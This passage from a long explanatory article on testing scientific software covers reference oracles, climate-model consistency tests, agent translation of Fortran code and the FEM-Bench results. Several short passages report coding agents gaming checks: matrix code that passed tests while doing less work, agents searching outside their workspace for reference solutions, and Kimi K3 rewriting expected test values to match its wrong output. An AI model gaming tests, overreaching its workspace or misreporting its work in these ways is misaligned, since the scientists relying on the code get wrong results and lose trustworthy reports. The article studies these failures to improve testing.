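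Although one package did consistently badly, different packages were furthest from the others at different steps, so Hatton could not have chosen the best one as a reference. Hatton adds in a later paper, *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method*, that each correction brought the packages closer together, but nobody could say what they were converging to because the rock itself is out of reach.

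### How independent a reference is

A separately developed program is the strongest reference, but Hatton notes that writing several versions costs several times as much as writing one, so scientists more often use a program that already exists. *Property Testing for Ocean Models* (2025) mentions a comparison of two established ocean models, FVCOM and ROMS. Existing programs often differ in their assumptions as well as their code, which makes disagreements slow to explain. *A Tale from the Trenches* describes this difficulty with four programs for predicting growth.

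A library is cheap and usually well tested, but it may replace only part of the calculation. SciPy, a Python library of scientific routines, contains a function called `expm` that can advance the ring to any time without taking steps:

```python
def reference(u, D, dx, time):
    I = np.eye(len(u))
    A = np.roll(I, 1, axis=0) + np.roll(I, -1, axis=0) - 2*I
    return expm(D * time / dx**2 * A) @ u
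```

The matrix `A` relates each cell to its neighbours, as the bracket in `step` does. SciPy's developers wrote `expm`, but the tester still has to write `dx**2`. A tester who believes the formula contains `dx` instead of `dx**2` would make the same mistake in both programs, and they would agree closely on the wrong answer.

Two correct programs can also disagree because they use different methods. In the earlier run with 50 cells and 500 steps, the correct solver gives 0.138731 for the warmest cell, and this reference gives 0.139272. The faulty solver that stops one step early gives 0.139280. A test with a tolerance of 0.0001 would therefore reject the correct solver and accept the faulty one. A second program that uses the solver's own formula avoids this problem.

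With language models, writing another implementation of the same program takes almost no effort. When several implementations are compared, the reliability of the majority answer depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

### Agreement among programs that models write

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same missile-defence program without consulting each other. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with five agent systems running 23 models. The agents wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 admission tests.

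Each admitted program then ran on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of these inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. The failures were concentrated in two parts of the specification, both of which require checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than necessary. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through them has a radius of about 5.

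Writing the programs in different languages did little to prevent shared mistakes. In 81 of the 146 different-language pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Taking the majority answer from groups of three programs still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that had caused more than half of all the individual failures. Voting can't help when two of the three programs confuse the circles, because they outvote the correct one. But 27 of the 48 programs never failed, including all 11 from the agent Codex, so agreement among the best current agents may be more trustworthy than these averages suggest.

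*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers more tasks but uses weaker models. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages. The researchers compared the number of tests that two solutions both failed with the number expected by chance. If one solution fails 6 of 30 tests and another fails 5, the expected number is 6 × 5 / 30 = 1. The overlap was significantly larger than expected by chance for 66 per cent of pairs on ordinary inputs and 72 per cent on extreme inputs. Some of the overlap arises because some tests are harder than others, but it affects a tester who relies on disagreement in the same way.

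A majority vote among five solutions raised the rate of fully correct programs from 88 to 91 per cent. This was 44 per cent of the improvement expected if the solutions had failed independently. The share was only 24 per cent when all five solutions came from the same model. Asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Several programs from one model are therefore the weakest reference, and combining different models helps only partly.

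One response is to require wider agreement. *NoTB* (2026) describes a tool for hardware designs that has models from several families write the same circuit and then proves which versions behave identically for every input. Requiring more families to agree reduces the number of accepted designs but increases confidence in each. The proof rules out accidental agreement on a few test inputs, but the models may still share a misunderstanding. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes a procedure that discards a test if trusted programs disagree about the answer. It does not take agreement to mean that the answer is correct, since the programs may share a defect.

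Ron and colleagues traced some of the shared failures to an ambiguous passage in the specification. Using different models gives little protection when the specification is flawed, a particular danger in research software.

### Comparing with an earlier version

An earlier version of a program is nearly always available for comparison, though it is not independent of the current one. If a programmer did not intend to change the results, any difference needs an explanation. According to *Property Testing for Ocean Models*, developers of ocean models put great emphasis on reproducing earlier output bit for bit.

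A new compiler or computer changes the rounding, so the outputs no longer match bit for bit. Allowing a tolerance does not solve this for models of the atmosphere, because they are chaotic and small differences grow. If a difference of 10⁻¹⁴ grew tenfold every two days, it would reach 1 after 28 days. Two correct runs would then predict different weather for the same day, although they would still describe the same climate.

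Developers of CESM, a large American climate model, therefore compare statistics. They use the ensemble consistency test, which Allison Baker and colleagues introduced in 2015. As *HECT* (2020) describes it, scientists first run a trusted version of the model many times on a trusted computer, changing the starting temperatures by only about 10⁻¹⁴ each time. The spread of the results shows how much the output can vary for no scientific reason. They then run the new version, or the same version on a new computer, and check whether its results fall within that spread.

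The model's many output variables tend to vary together. For example, a run with warmer air usually also has moister air, so checking every variable separately would count one difference several times. The test instead uses principal components, which are combinations of the variables chosen to be uncorrelated across the trusted runs, and gives each run a score on each component.

The rule for passing has to allow for chance. If there are 50 components, and the accepted range for each contains 95 per cent of the trusted runs, a correct new run would miss two or three of the ranges by chance. If the test makes three new runs and fails the program only when all three miss the range for the same component, the chance of a false alarm is about 50 × 0.05³, or 0.6 per cent. A fault that shifts the climate would probably push the same components out of range in all three runs.

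Scientists used the test when CESM moved from the supercomputer Yellowstone to its successor, Cheyenne. A failed test does not show where the fault is. *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018) describes a "Fail" whose cause took data analysis, knowledge of climate science, experience with the code and intuition to find. A pass means only that the new results are statistically indistinguishable from the old ones, which may be wrong. *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025) notes that many changes, such as a new physical process, are supposed to alter the results, so a comparison with the old version cannot show whether the new results are right.

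*CLM-JAX v3.2.46* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to check a complete rewrite of CESM's land model in Python. The researchers ran the original ten times with tiny changes to the soil temperature and took the median difference between pairs of runs as a baseline. Across 32 variables and five simulated years, the rewrite generally differed from the original by less than this baseline. Every mistake the researchers found in the rewrite during development had raised the difference well above the baseline. This suggests that the check is sensitive, though they could not test it on mistakes they had not found.

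### When an agent translates old code

Many scientific programs are in Fortran, a language that many graphics processors do not support directly. Laboratories are therefore translating these programs into C++ with Kokkos, a library that lets the same code run on processors from different manufacturers. The old program can serve as the oracle for the new one, which gives an agent thousands of expected results without anybody having to calculate them.

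*From Legacy Fortran to Portable Kokkos* (Gupta, Kamalakkannan et al., 2025) describes a group of agents that convert Fortran code to Kokkos without human help. One agent translates the code, and others compile it, run it and repair errors. A testing agent then runs the old and new programs on the same inputs at several sizes and checks that the outputs match within a tolerance. An agent then tries to make the new program faster, and the tests run again after each change.

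In the October 2026 revision of the study, four models each tried to translate six short numerical programs, with five attempts per program. GPT-5 produced a translation that passed the tests in 29 of 30 attempts, o4-mini-high in 28, and two open models in 19 each. These rates depend on the quality of the tests, which was uneven. One program draws random numbers, and its test checked only that the output was not zero. The test could easily have checked the share of random points the program accepts, which should be π/4, or 78.5 per cent. With 262,144 points, the standard error of that share is 0.08 percentage points.

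A few versions of a matrix multiplication program passed the tests although they did less work than the task required. The researchers noticed because the reported speeds were above the processor's physical limit. They suggest varying the inputs between trials, since the tests had always used the same ones. An agent that optimises a program against a fixed comparison has an incentive to find such shortcuts, as does a coding model rewarded for passing weak tests.

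*Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (Ren, Shimokawabe and Yashiro, 2026) describes a much larger translation, checked with several kinds of comparison. Under human direction, Claude Code translated the main parts of NICAM, a Japanese climate model, from about 140,000 lines of Fortran into 35,000 lines of C++. Before the agent translated a routine, the old program saved the routine's inputs and outputs to a file. The new routine then had to reproduce the outputs with a relative error of at most 10⁻¹³ or an absolute error of at most 10⁻¹², with a few documented exceptions.

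These tests missed an error in the heat radiation that reaches the ground. The complete model has to calculate the surface temperature when it starts, and the agent had left out that step. The tests of individual routines read the correct temperature from the saved files, so they all passed. The researchers found the error only when they ran the whole model briefly and compared its energy budget with the original's.

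To check the finished translation, the researchers ran 100 slightly different simulations with each program and measured how many standard deviations each new result lay from the old program's average. The two sets of results were statistically consistent. Ren and colleagues also mention similar translations of the ocean model FESOM2 and the plasma simulation ORB5, both supervised by experts. The FESOM2 developers translated the Fortran code to C first, so they could check the change of language before introducing parallel code.

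In all these comparisons, faults in the old program carry over to the new one, and an agent that corrected a fault would fail the comparison. The old program is therefore worth testing against an exact solution or a scaling relation before anyone translates it.

### Parallel programs

Large simulations divide their work among many threads or processes. The usual oracle is a serial run, in which a single thread does all the work. For a correct heat solver, the value in each cell should match exactly between the two runs, because the cell undergoes the same arithmetic whichever thread handles it. The total heat may differ in the last digits, because the threads add the cell values in a different order.

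A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on the order in which threads read and write shared data. Suppose several threads overwrite the row of temperatures in place, starting from [0, 0, 1, 0, 0] with r = 0.25. If the thread for the second cell reads the middle cell before it changes, the second cell correctly becomes 0.25. If it reads the middle cell after another thread has lowered it to 0.5, the second cell becomes 0.125. The program can give the right answer many times before it gives a wrong one. If the fault appears in 1 per cent of runs, a single comparison will almost certainly miss it, and a 95 per cent chance of seeing it requires about 300 runs.

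The number of processes also matters. Suppose four processes each hold three cells of a 12-cell ring. Before every step, they must exchange the temperatures at their borders. A run with one process never executes the exchange code. Even with four processes, if the test starts with a warm spot in the middle of one process's cells and takes a single step, the result does not depend on the exchange. A useful test puts heat beside every border and tries several process counts, including one that does not divide 12 evenly, such as five.

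In *HPC-Bench*, Cui, Lim and colleagues (2026) use serial output to grade code that models have rewritten to run faster. They removed the parallel instructions from 92 programs and compared each rewritten version's output with the serial output at five problem sizes. In the main comparison, for single-threaded code, models had a 67 to 72 per cent chance of producing at least one version in three attempts that was correct and no slower than the original. For parallel code on 16 threads, the chance was 27 to 36 per cent. Because the score combines correctness with speed, some of the difference may come from code that was correct but slow.

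There is less evidence about how well models write tests for parallel programs. *LLM4VV* (Sollenberger, Ali Zada and colleagues, 2025) examined a special case, tests for compilers that support OpenMP and OpenACC. These are sets of instructions that programmers use to mark the parts of a program to run in parallel. The researchers used four styles of prompt to have six open models write tests for particular combinations of instructions. They then built the tests with an already validated compiler and ran those that compiled.

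A test can pass this check without using the parallel feature, so the researchers also tried the models as judges. They took tests that people had written and gave the models two copies of each, one intact and one with a deliberate mistake, such as a missing semicolon or a missing step in managing memory. They plan to pair the model that writes the best tests with the one that judges them best. In an earlier study that Sollenberger and colleagues cite, ChatGPT-4 wrote tests for OpenMP, and 86 per cent of the C tests compiled, but only 54 per cent of the Fortran tests did. Current models would probably do better.

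Compiling also takes more work on a supercomputer than on a laptop. Gupta and colleagues' agents had to load the right compiler and libraries for each type of processor and submit every build and run to the machine's job scheduler. Compilation errors were the most common failure the agents repaired. The researchers limited each job to 30 minutes. A test generator that needs ten rounds of repair may have to wait in the queue ten times, so most of its tests should use problems small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

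Small test problems can reveal many faults, including those at process borders. Even the ensemble test for CESM has a version that needs only nine time steps. Other faults take longer to appear. The land model that Yuan and colleagues rewrote updates some quantities once a year, and an error in them shows only in a run that continues into the next year. At the speeds they report, five simulated years take about nine hours on one graphics processor, while the original model needs at least a day on 64 processor cores for the same period. A test that starts from a saved state on 31 December would reach the yearly update within 48 half-hour steps.

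## How well models test finite element code

Benchmarks of scientific programming usually grade only the programs that models write, but FEM-Bench also grades the tests they write. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues published its first results in December 2025. Its tasks come from structural engineering, where many programs use the finite element method to calculate how far a beam bends or what load makes a column buckle.

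The finite element method divides an object into small pieces, called elements, that meet at points called nodes. Each element behaves roughly like a spring, in which the force equals the stiffness times the distance the spring stretches. The program calculates the stiffness of every element and combines the results into a stiffness matrix, K, for the whole structure. It then solves F = KΔ for Δ, where F lists the forces at the nodes and Δ lists how far each node moves, which gives the deformed shape. Elements serve a similar purpose to the cells of the heat solver, but they can be irregular, so they can follow the outline of a bridge or a bone.

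### How FEM-Bench scores a test

In the test-writing part of FEM-Bench, the prompt gives the model a Python function's name, its arguments and a detailed description of what it computes. The prompt also names each test the model has to write and describes what the test should check. It leaves out the function's code, so faulty code cannot mislead the model the way it misled models in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiments on ordinary programs.

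The benchmark software then runs each test on a reference implementation and on one or more versions with planted faults. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues wrote the reference implementations themselves and compared them with known solutions. A test earns credit only if it accepts the reference and rejects the faulty versions:

```
score of a test    = 1  if it accepts the reference and rejects
                        every faulty version assigned to it
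                   = 0  otherwise
score of a trial   = mean score of the tests written in it
joint test success = mean over the trials of each task,
                     then over all tasks
```

A trial is one attempt at a task. Suppose a model writes four tests in a trial. Two accept the reference and reject the faulty versions, one accepts every program, and one rejects every program. Only the first two count as correct, so the trial scores 2/4, or 50 per cent. Researchers who train models to write tests also base the reward on whether a test accepts the reference and rejects the faulty versions.

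The planted faults range from subtle to absurd. One faulty function multiplies two vectors in the wrong order when it converts from a beam's own axes to those of the whole structure. Another calculates areas that are a quarter of the correct size. Several return only zeros, only ones or random numbers.

### The beam with two values swapped

One of the simplest tasks involves a function that returns the stiffness matrix of a straight beam. Each end of the beam can move in three directions and turn about three axes, which gives 12 possible movements and a 12-by-12 matrix. The function's arguments include the beam's length, L, the material's resistance to stretching, E, and two second moments of area, Iy and Iz, which measure how strongly the shape of the cross-section resists bending about each of two axes. These two values are very different for a ruler, which bends easily when flat but hardly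 at all when on its edge.

The planted fault swaps Iy and Iz. This gives the correct stiffness matrix for the same beam rotated 90 degrees about its long axis, so the faulty matrix has every general property that a beam's stiffness matrix should have. For example, it passes the checks that the matrix is symmetric and that moving the whole beam without bending it requires no force.

The first of the benchmark's own two tests makes these checks and then compares individual entries with their formulas. With the test's values of L = 2, Iy = 8 and Iz = 6, one entry should be 12·E·Iz/L³ = 9E, but the faulty function returns 12E.

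The second test uses a cantilever, a beam fixed at one end and free at the other. It pushes the free end with a force F and compares the movement with the exact solution:

```
deflection = F * L**3 / (3 * E * I)
```

The value of I is Iy or Iz, depending on the direction of the push. With the values in the test, a force of 100 newtons should move the end by 0.032 millimetres in one direction and 0.021 in the other. The faulty function swaps these two results, so the test fails. A beam with a square cross-section would hide the fault because its two moments are equal, just as dx = 1 hides the heat solver's missing exponent.

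Ten models tried this task, and six wrote the function correctly. Only GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote two tests that both earned credit, though GPT-5 got the function itself wrong.

Across all 33 tasks, with one attempt at each, GPT-5 had the highest joint test success at 73.8 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 71.9 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro at 71.6 per cent. GPT-5 ranked fifth at writing the functions themselves, with 22 of 33 correct, compared with 29 for Gemini 3 Pro.

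The hardest functions to test calculated the load at which a frame buckles. Nine of the ten models wrote correct code for this calculation when the prompt supplied all the helper functions, which do parts of it, but none wrote a test that earned credit. Almost any serious test would reject the faulty versions, which return only zeros or only ones, so most of the models' tests probably failed because they also rejected the correct program. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models' training data may have contained few physics-based tests. These models are now old, but a newer study also found that models were better at writing code than at testing it.

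### Harder tasks and newer models

Hamdi and colleagues added 17 harder tasks to the benchmark in November 2026, involving metals that stay bent after the load is gone, rubber-like materials, joined surfaces that pull apart, and vibrating structures. Fifteen models tried each task five times, writing the function in one set of trials and the tests in another. Models gave a single response per trial and could not run or correct anything. The table shows seven of the models.

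| Model | Joint test success | Functions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.3% | 54.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.9% | 87.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.7% | 52.9% |

Claude Fable 5.1 was the best of the 15 models at writing functions but only eighth at writing tests. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model, was eleventh at functions and third at tests. A function is scored as right or wrong as a whole, while a set of tests can earn partial credit, so the percentages in the two columns are not directly comparable, but the rankings are. The rankings differ enough to show that writing scientific code and testing it are partly separate skills. A research group that chooses a model for its coding ability may therefore get one that is mediocre at writing tests.

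Two of the tasks suggest why. The first is a set of formulas for the Specht triangle, an element that describes how a thin plate curves between three corners. The models wrote the formulas correctly in only 4 of 75 attempts, yet seven of the models scored 100 per cent on the tests. The formulas are long, but they must take simple, known values at the corners, and a test can check those values without containing the formulas.

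The second task is a program that uses such triangles to calculate how a whole plate bends. Given five helper functions, 14 of the 15 models wrote this program correctly every time. The models did much worse at writing tests for it. The three OpenAI models scored between 45 and 75 per cent, and no other model scored above 15 per cent. A programmer mainly has to connect the helpers, whereas a tester has to set up a plate with supports and loads and know from theory how far it should bend.

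The study covers a narrow range of problems. Its 17 tasks involve only 11 different functions, because some tasks differ only in how many helper functions the model receives. The much larger *PDEAgent-Bench* grades only solvers, so it does not measure how well models write tests.

### Rejecting correct programs

A low joint test success score can mean that tests accept faulty code or that they reject correct code, and the score does not distinguish between the two. Accepting faulty code gives scientists false confidence, while rejecting correct code wastes their time.

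In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had nineteen models write programs that check whether someone else's solution to a task is valid. The tasks were outside science, such as handling a bank customer's request or repairing software. The researchers ran these checkers on 4,993 solutions and measured separately how often they accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones. The best model in the main comparison, GPT-6 Astra, wrote checkers that accepted 67.4 per cent of the valid solutions and rejected 94.6 per cent of the invalid ones. Every other model was also better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. For the nine models whose records the researchers examined more closely, 88 to 96 per cent of the wrongly rejected solutions came from checkers that rejected every solution to a task.

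In one case, a valid solution could include a harmless look-up of a customer's earlier disputes. GPT-6 Astra's checker left this look-up off its list of permitted operations, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. The model had invented a solution to try out the checker, but that solution also omitted the look-up. The model submitted the checker without ever seeing it accept a complete, correct solution.

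The results for buckling suggest that tests of finite element code may well fail in the same way, but nobody has reported the two error rates separately for the newer tasks.

Yin and colleagues also included several valid solutions to each task, because a checker can accept the expected solution but wrongly reject another. FEM-Bench has only one correct program per task, so a test that wrongly rejects other correct programs would still get full credit. Its detailed task descriptions reduce this problem. For the vibration task, for example, the description specifies the node order, the time-stepping rule and the layout of the results, so any two correct programs should give nearly the same numbers. Research code rarely comes with such a description, and two correct programs that use different methods can differ by far more than rounding error, as the heat solver and its matrix-based reference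 do.

### Wrong programs that passed their own tests

Hamdi and colleagues also let six of the models work as agents, which could run, test and revise their code before submitting it. Each model worked in both SimpleAgent, which only allows running Python code and submitting an answer, and OpenHands, a general framework with files, a command line and a web browser. In preliminary runs, agents had searched outside their workspace for the reference solutions, so the researchers blocked access to those files.

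Of 1,020 runs, 926 ended with a program, and 249 of those programs were wrong. In all 249 cases, the agent had tested its program in some way before submitting it. The researchers sorted the weaknesses in these tests into six kinds, and a case could have several.

| Weakness | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow test cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration solver only on a cube lined up with the axes. The solver failed on a distorted mesh. |
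| General consistency checks | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took a symmetric stiffness matrix and similar properties as proof that its solver was right. It also failed on a distorted mesh. |
| Errors shared by code and test | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misunderstood a material parameter and used the same wrong meaning in its expected results. |
| Tests altered to fit the output | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output. |
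| Unchecked late changes | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula after its tests had passed. The new version gave an impossible negative value. |
| Over-permissive assertions | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so a result of zero would have passed. |

Of the 249 cases, 220 had at least one of the first two weaknesses, narrow test cases and general checks, and 137 had both. The two are easy to confuse, but narrow test cases leave part of the program untested, whereas general checks accept too many wrong answers from the code that is run.

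A cube lined up with the axes is a poor test case because many of the geometric terms are zero. A finite element program uses a small matrix to convert between a standard element and the real one. For such a cube, this matrix is zero off the diagonal, so a program that mistakenly swaps its rows and columns still gets the right answer. In a distorted element, the off-diagonal entries are not zero, and the mistake changes the result.

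The swapped beam shows a weakness of general checks. An agent probably chooses them because they require much less theory than calculating the exact deflection of a particular structure.

Errors shared by an agent's code and tests are harder for the agent to notice because the tests pass. Stronger models also make these errors, which were present in 7 of Claude Opus 5's 19 wrong submissions and 11 of GPT-5.6 Luna's 68, though Opus 5's total is too small for a firm comparison. More testing by the same agent would not help much if every new expected result relied on the same misunderstanding.

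Kimi K3 altered its tests in 10 of its 37 wrong submissions, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in none of its 26. A test generator's repair loop can also alter tests in this way. Over-permissive assertions were rare. The example in the table has a familiar fault, an absolute tolerance that is too large for a small quantity.

Better software around the model could prevent most of the late changes. Fourteen of the 15 occurred in SimpleAgent, which accepts a program if the last code the agent ran finished without an error. It does not check that the agent tested the version it submitted. Rerunning the saved tests on the final version would ensure that the submitted program had been tested.

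The researchers read more than 20 of the failed runs to define these categories, and three language models then labelled every case independently. All three agreed on 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth model, GPT-6 Astra, decided the rest. The percentages are therefore approximate, but the first two categories are so far ahead that a moderate number of wrong labels would not change the order.

The shares also cover only wrong programs. Agents that submitted correct programs may have tested them just as narrowly and succeeded through luck or coding skill. Measuring how much a narrow test raises the risk of a wrong answer would require labeling the 677 correct programs in the same way.

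### Separating the coder from the tester

Because many agents had approved their own mistakes, Hamdi and colleagues tried giving the two jobs to different agents. Both agents read the task description, but each has its own conversation and cannot see the other's. The work proceeds in rounds:

1. The coder writes the function. It may run its own code up to three times, and then has to hand over a version.
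2. The tester receives a compiled version that it can run, without the source code. It writes tests based on the task description.
3. The tester sends the coder written comments and the names of the tests that failed. The coder does not see the tests themselves.
4. The coder submits a new version, and the system runs all the saved tests on it again. The tester can add tests, and can also rewrite or remove old ones.
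5. Only the tester can approve the final version, and only if there is at least one test and every test passes.

This arrangement addresses several of the six weaknesses. The tester has not seen the coder's reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat the coder's misunderstandings. The coder cannot weaken a failing test or change the program after approval. Hiding the source code also keeps faulty lines out of the tester's prompt. However, the tester could probably recover much of the source, since compiled Python is fairly easy to turn back into readable code.

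The researchers tested Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in both roles, with five trials of each task. They were interested in consistency, because a system that succeeds only on its second or third attempt does not help a scientist who asks for a program once, unless someone can tell which attempt is right. They therefore estimated the chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed. The estimate is the share of the ten possible groups of three trials that contain no failure. It is 100 per cent for five successes, 40 per cent for four, 10 per cent for three and zero for fewer.

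With Astra as the coder and Fable as the tester, all five trials succeeded on 15 of the 17 tasks. One of the other tasks had three successes and the other had one, so the average is:

```
(15 * 100% + 10% + 0%) / 17 = 88.8%
```

The same figure was 68.8 per cent for Astra and 79.4 per cent for Fable when each wrote the function in a single response. With the roles reversed, the pair reached 84.7 per cent. The 85 runs of the better pairing cost $65.72, or about 77 cents each.

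Surprisingly, Fable did at least as well as Astra in the tester's role, despite a joint test success of only 49.9 per cent in the single-response trials. As a tester, Fable could run its tests, examine the results and correct its mistakes, which those trials did not allow. The difference between the pairings, 79 correct programs out of 85 compared with 75, is too small to show that Fable is the better tester.

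### How the tester found two errors in one program

In one run with the roles reversed, Fable had to write a complete solver for rubber-like materials without any helper functions. Its first version matched an exact solution for a uniform stretch almost perfectly, but it failed seven of Astra's 15 tests, which also tried other loads and meshes.

Large deformations make the equations nonlinear, so the solver starts with a guess and improves it repeatedly. Each improvement uses the tangent, a matrix that describes how the forces change when the nodes move slightly. Fable corrected the calculation of this matrix in response to Astra's comments, and the number of failing tests fell from seven to four.

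Astra then added the test that moved every point on the boundary by the same distance. Every point inside should move by that distance too, since nothing is stretched. The test exposed a wrong derivative in the formulas that describe how movement varies inside an element.

A one-dimensional element of length 1 shows why this test works. The program calculates the stretch by multiplying the movement of the left end by −1 and that of the right end by 1, then adding the results. If both ends move by 0.1, the stretch is −0.1 + 0.1 = 0. If a mistake changes the second factor to 0.9, the result is −0.1 + 0.09 = −0.01, so the program calculates forces from a compression that does not exist.

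Astra had not removed any of its tests, and the third version passed all 27 accumulated by then, as well as the benchmark's independent checks. The test that exposed the wrong derivative was a general consistency check. Many failed agents had relied on the same kind of check, but they wrongly treated a pass as proof that the rest of the program was correct.

### How much the second agent contributed

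The comparison with single responses exaggerates the benefit of a separate tester. The pair could run code and revise it many times, but the single models could not run or revise code at all. The researchers did not try Astra or Fable as agents working alone. Running and revising code can help considerably without a second agent. With SimpleAgent, the chance of three successes in three attempts rose from 65.9 per cent in single responses to 77.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5, and from 52.4 to 64.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It fell slightly for GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.2.

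Some of the 20-point gain over Astra's single responses therefore probably comes from running the code, and some may come from the extra computing time. Hamdi and colleagues recommend comparing separate coders and testers with single agents that have the same computing budget. The hyperelastic solver is good evidence that a second agent can find errors the first one missed, but the size of the average benefit will be unknown until somebody makes this comparison.

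The tester also approved some wrong programs. All six wrong programs from the better pairing came from two tasks, the Specht triangle and the plate solver without helper functions. Fable approved five versions of the Specht formulas, and four of them were wrong. With the roles reversed, Astra also approved four wrong versions out of five.

Both models had scored 100 per cent in joint test success on this function. In those trials, the prompt described which properties to test, and the tests only had to reject faulty versions that the researchers had planted. The mistakes that a capable coder made while trying to get the formulas right were apparently much harder to detect.

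## What researchers check and what they would have to supply

Hamdi and colleagues gave their agents a detailed description of every task. Many research groups could not do the same. In *Testing Research Software*, Eisty, Kanewala and Carver (2025) asked developers of research software whether their projects had written test requirements, and 77 of 130 said no. Without written requirements, a test generator would have to get this information from the scientists, so it matters what they already check and what they could write down.

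### How scientists test their software

Eisty and colleagues received 131 usable responses, mostly from research software engineers. Even in this group, only 17 had taken a course on testing as part of a degree. Only 36 worked on a project with staff assigned to testing or quality assurance, so on most projects the people who write the code presumably also write the tests.

Unit tests were the most common kind (116 respondents), followed by regression tests (106). Nearly all respondents (124) designed test inputs by hand, and 22 used tools. Nobody mentioned Pynguin or a similar generator.

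The respondents ranked designing test cases, judging the quality of tests and judging outputs as the hardest tasks. Of 129 people, 75 often or frequently had trouble working out the expected output, and none said they never did. One respondent could estimate answers only to within 20 per cent. Choosing tolerances was difficult for 79 of 126. About half of the respondents from science projects said that trouble with expected outputs limited the tests they ran, compared with a quarter of those from computer science projects. Metamorphic relations can help when the right answer is unknown, but Eisty and colleagues note that no respondent mentioned them.

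Most of these obstacles are old. Kanewala and Bieman, who searched the literature in January 2013, had already identified unknown answers, awkward tolerances and developers with little training. They also described a cultural difference, in that scientists tend to treat the code and the scientific model as one thing. Scientists therefore run the code to assess the model and may not look for faults in the code itself. They also tend to test only the problem they first wrote the program for. A group that had always run the heat solver with dx = 1 would have no reason to notice a missing exponent until somebody changed dx.

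Universities seldom reward this work. *No Free Lunch* (2024) describes one way around the labour shortage, in which students on a software testing course in Sweden wrote a test suite for a real research program.

Testing is rarer among scientists who program only as part of their research. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covered 868 of them, nearly all in the United States and many graduate students. Fewer than half of those who knew about unit, regression or system tests used them regularly. Almost a fifth of the sample had never heard of testing, code review, version control or continuous integration, which builds and tests a program automatically after each change. More experienced programmers used these practices more, with a correlation of 0.29.

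### How they check code that AI has written

In the same survey, 527 people described one recent task they had used an AI tool for and how they had decided whether the result was acceptable. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) sorts the 506 usable accounts by the checks they mentioned, and an account could mention several.

| Check | Share of accounts |
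|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Relied on knowledge of the field or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared with a known or earlier result | 7.5% |
| Used a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 2.0% |
| Checked the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |

People may have done more than they wrote down. The researchers also counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the account clearly meant a test suite, so the true share for test suites may be somewhat higher.

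The checks depended on the task. Of 100 people who had made a plot, 56 judged the result by looking at it, which is reasonable if they had only changed the colours. Of 88 who had fixed an error, 31 reported only that they ran the code again. Rerunning the code shows that the error message has gone, but the repair may have changed the scientific results. People who had used AI for mathematical or scientific computing were more careful, and 34 of 59 described more than one check. One compared the output with a few electric currents calculated by hand. Among those doing statistics, one tried the code on a small dataset with a known answer, and another checked that a matrix was symmetric.

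These last three checks are effectively tests. If the scientists had saved them as code, they could have repeated them after every change.

Experience had little to do with which of the five most common checks people used. Test suites were not among those five, so this result need not conflict with the finding that experienced programmers test more. People with less than about four years of programming tended to trust the tool more than themselves, while people with more experience tended to trust themselves more.

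Respondents' confidence in their own evaluation had no clear connection with the checks they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool (a correlation of 0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (0.30). In the 2025 paper, O'Brien and colleagues also found that people who felt most productive with AI tended to accept the longest blocks of code at once. That accounts for only about a tenth of the variation, and some of them rewrote the code afterwards. Still, feeling confident or productive is not good evidence that somebody has checked the code well.

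### What a person has to state

A generator can determine from `heat.py` that r depends on D, dx and dt, and that `run` stops if r is above 0.5. The file does not give the units or the equation that the formula approximates, or show whether an omission is deliberate. Even the correct version of `run` accepts D = −1, because r is then negative. Heat then flows from cold cells to warm ones, as in the solver that subtracts the bracket instead of adding it.

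A good language model could probably fill in most of the missing facts for the heat equation, which is in many textbooks, but it would have more trouble with a new method. It also can't work out how much error is acceptable, because that depends on what the results are for. An engineer checking whether a part will overheat can accept a larger error than a physicist using the cooling rate to measure D.

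The scientist could supply these facts in a short specification. The numbers below are for a ring 1 metre in circumference with D = 0.0001 m²/s, close to the value for copper.

| Entry | What the scientist states | Test it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | ∂u/∂t = D ∂²u/∂x² on a closed ring, with constant D | After 500 seconds, a single sine wave has 0.1389 of its starting height |
| Acceptable error | 0.002 of the starting height, for one wave on 20 cells | The height in the previous test is between 0.1369 and 0.1409 |
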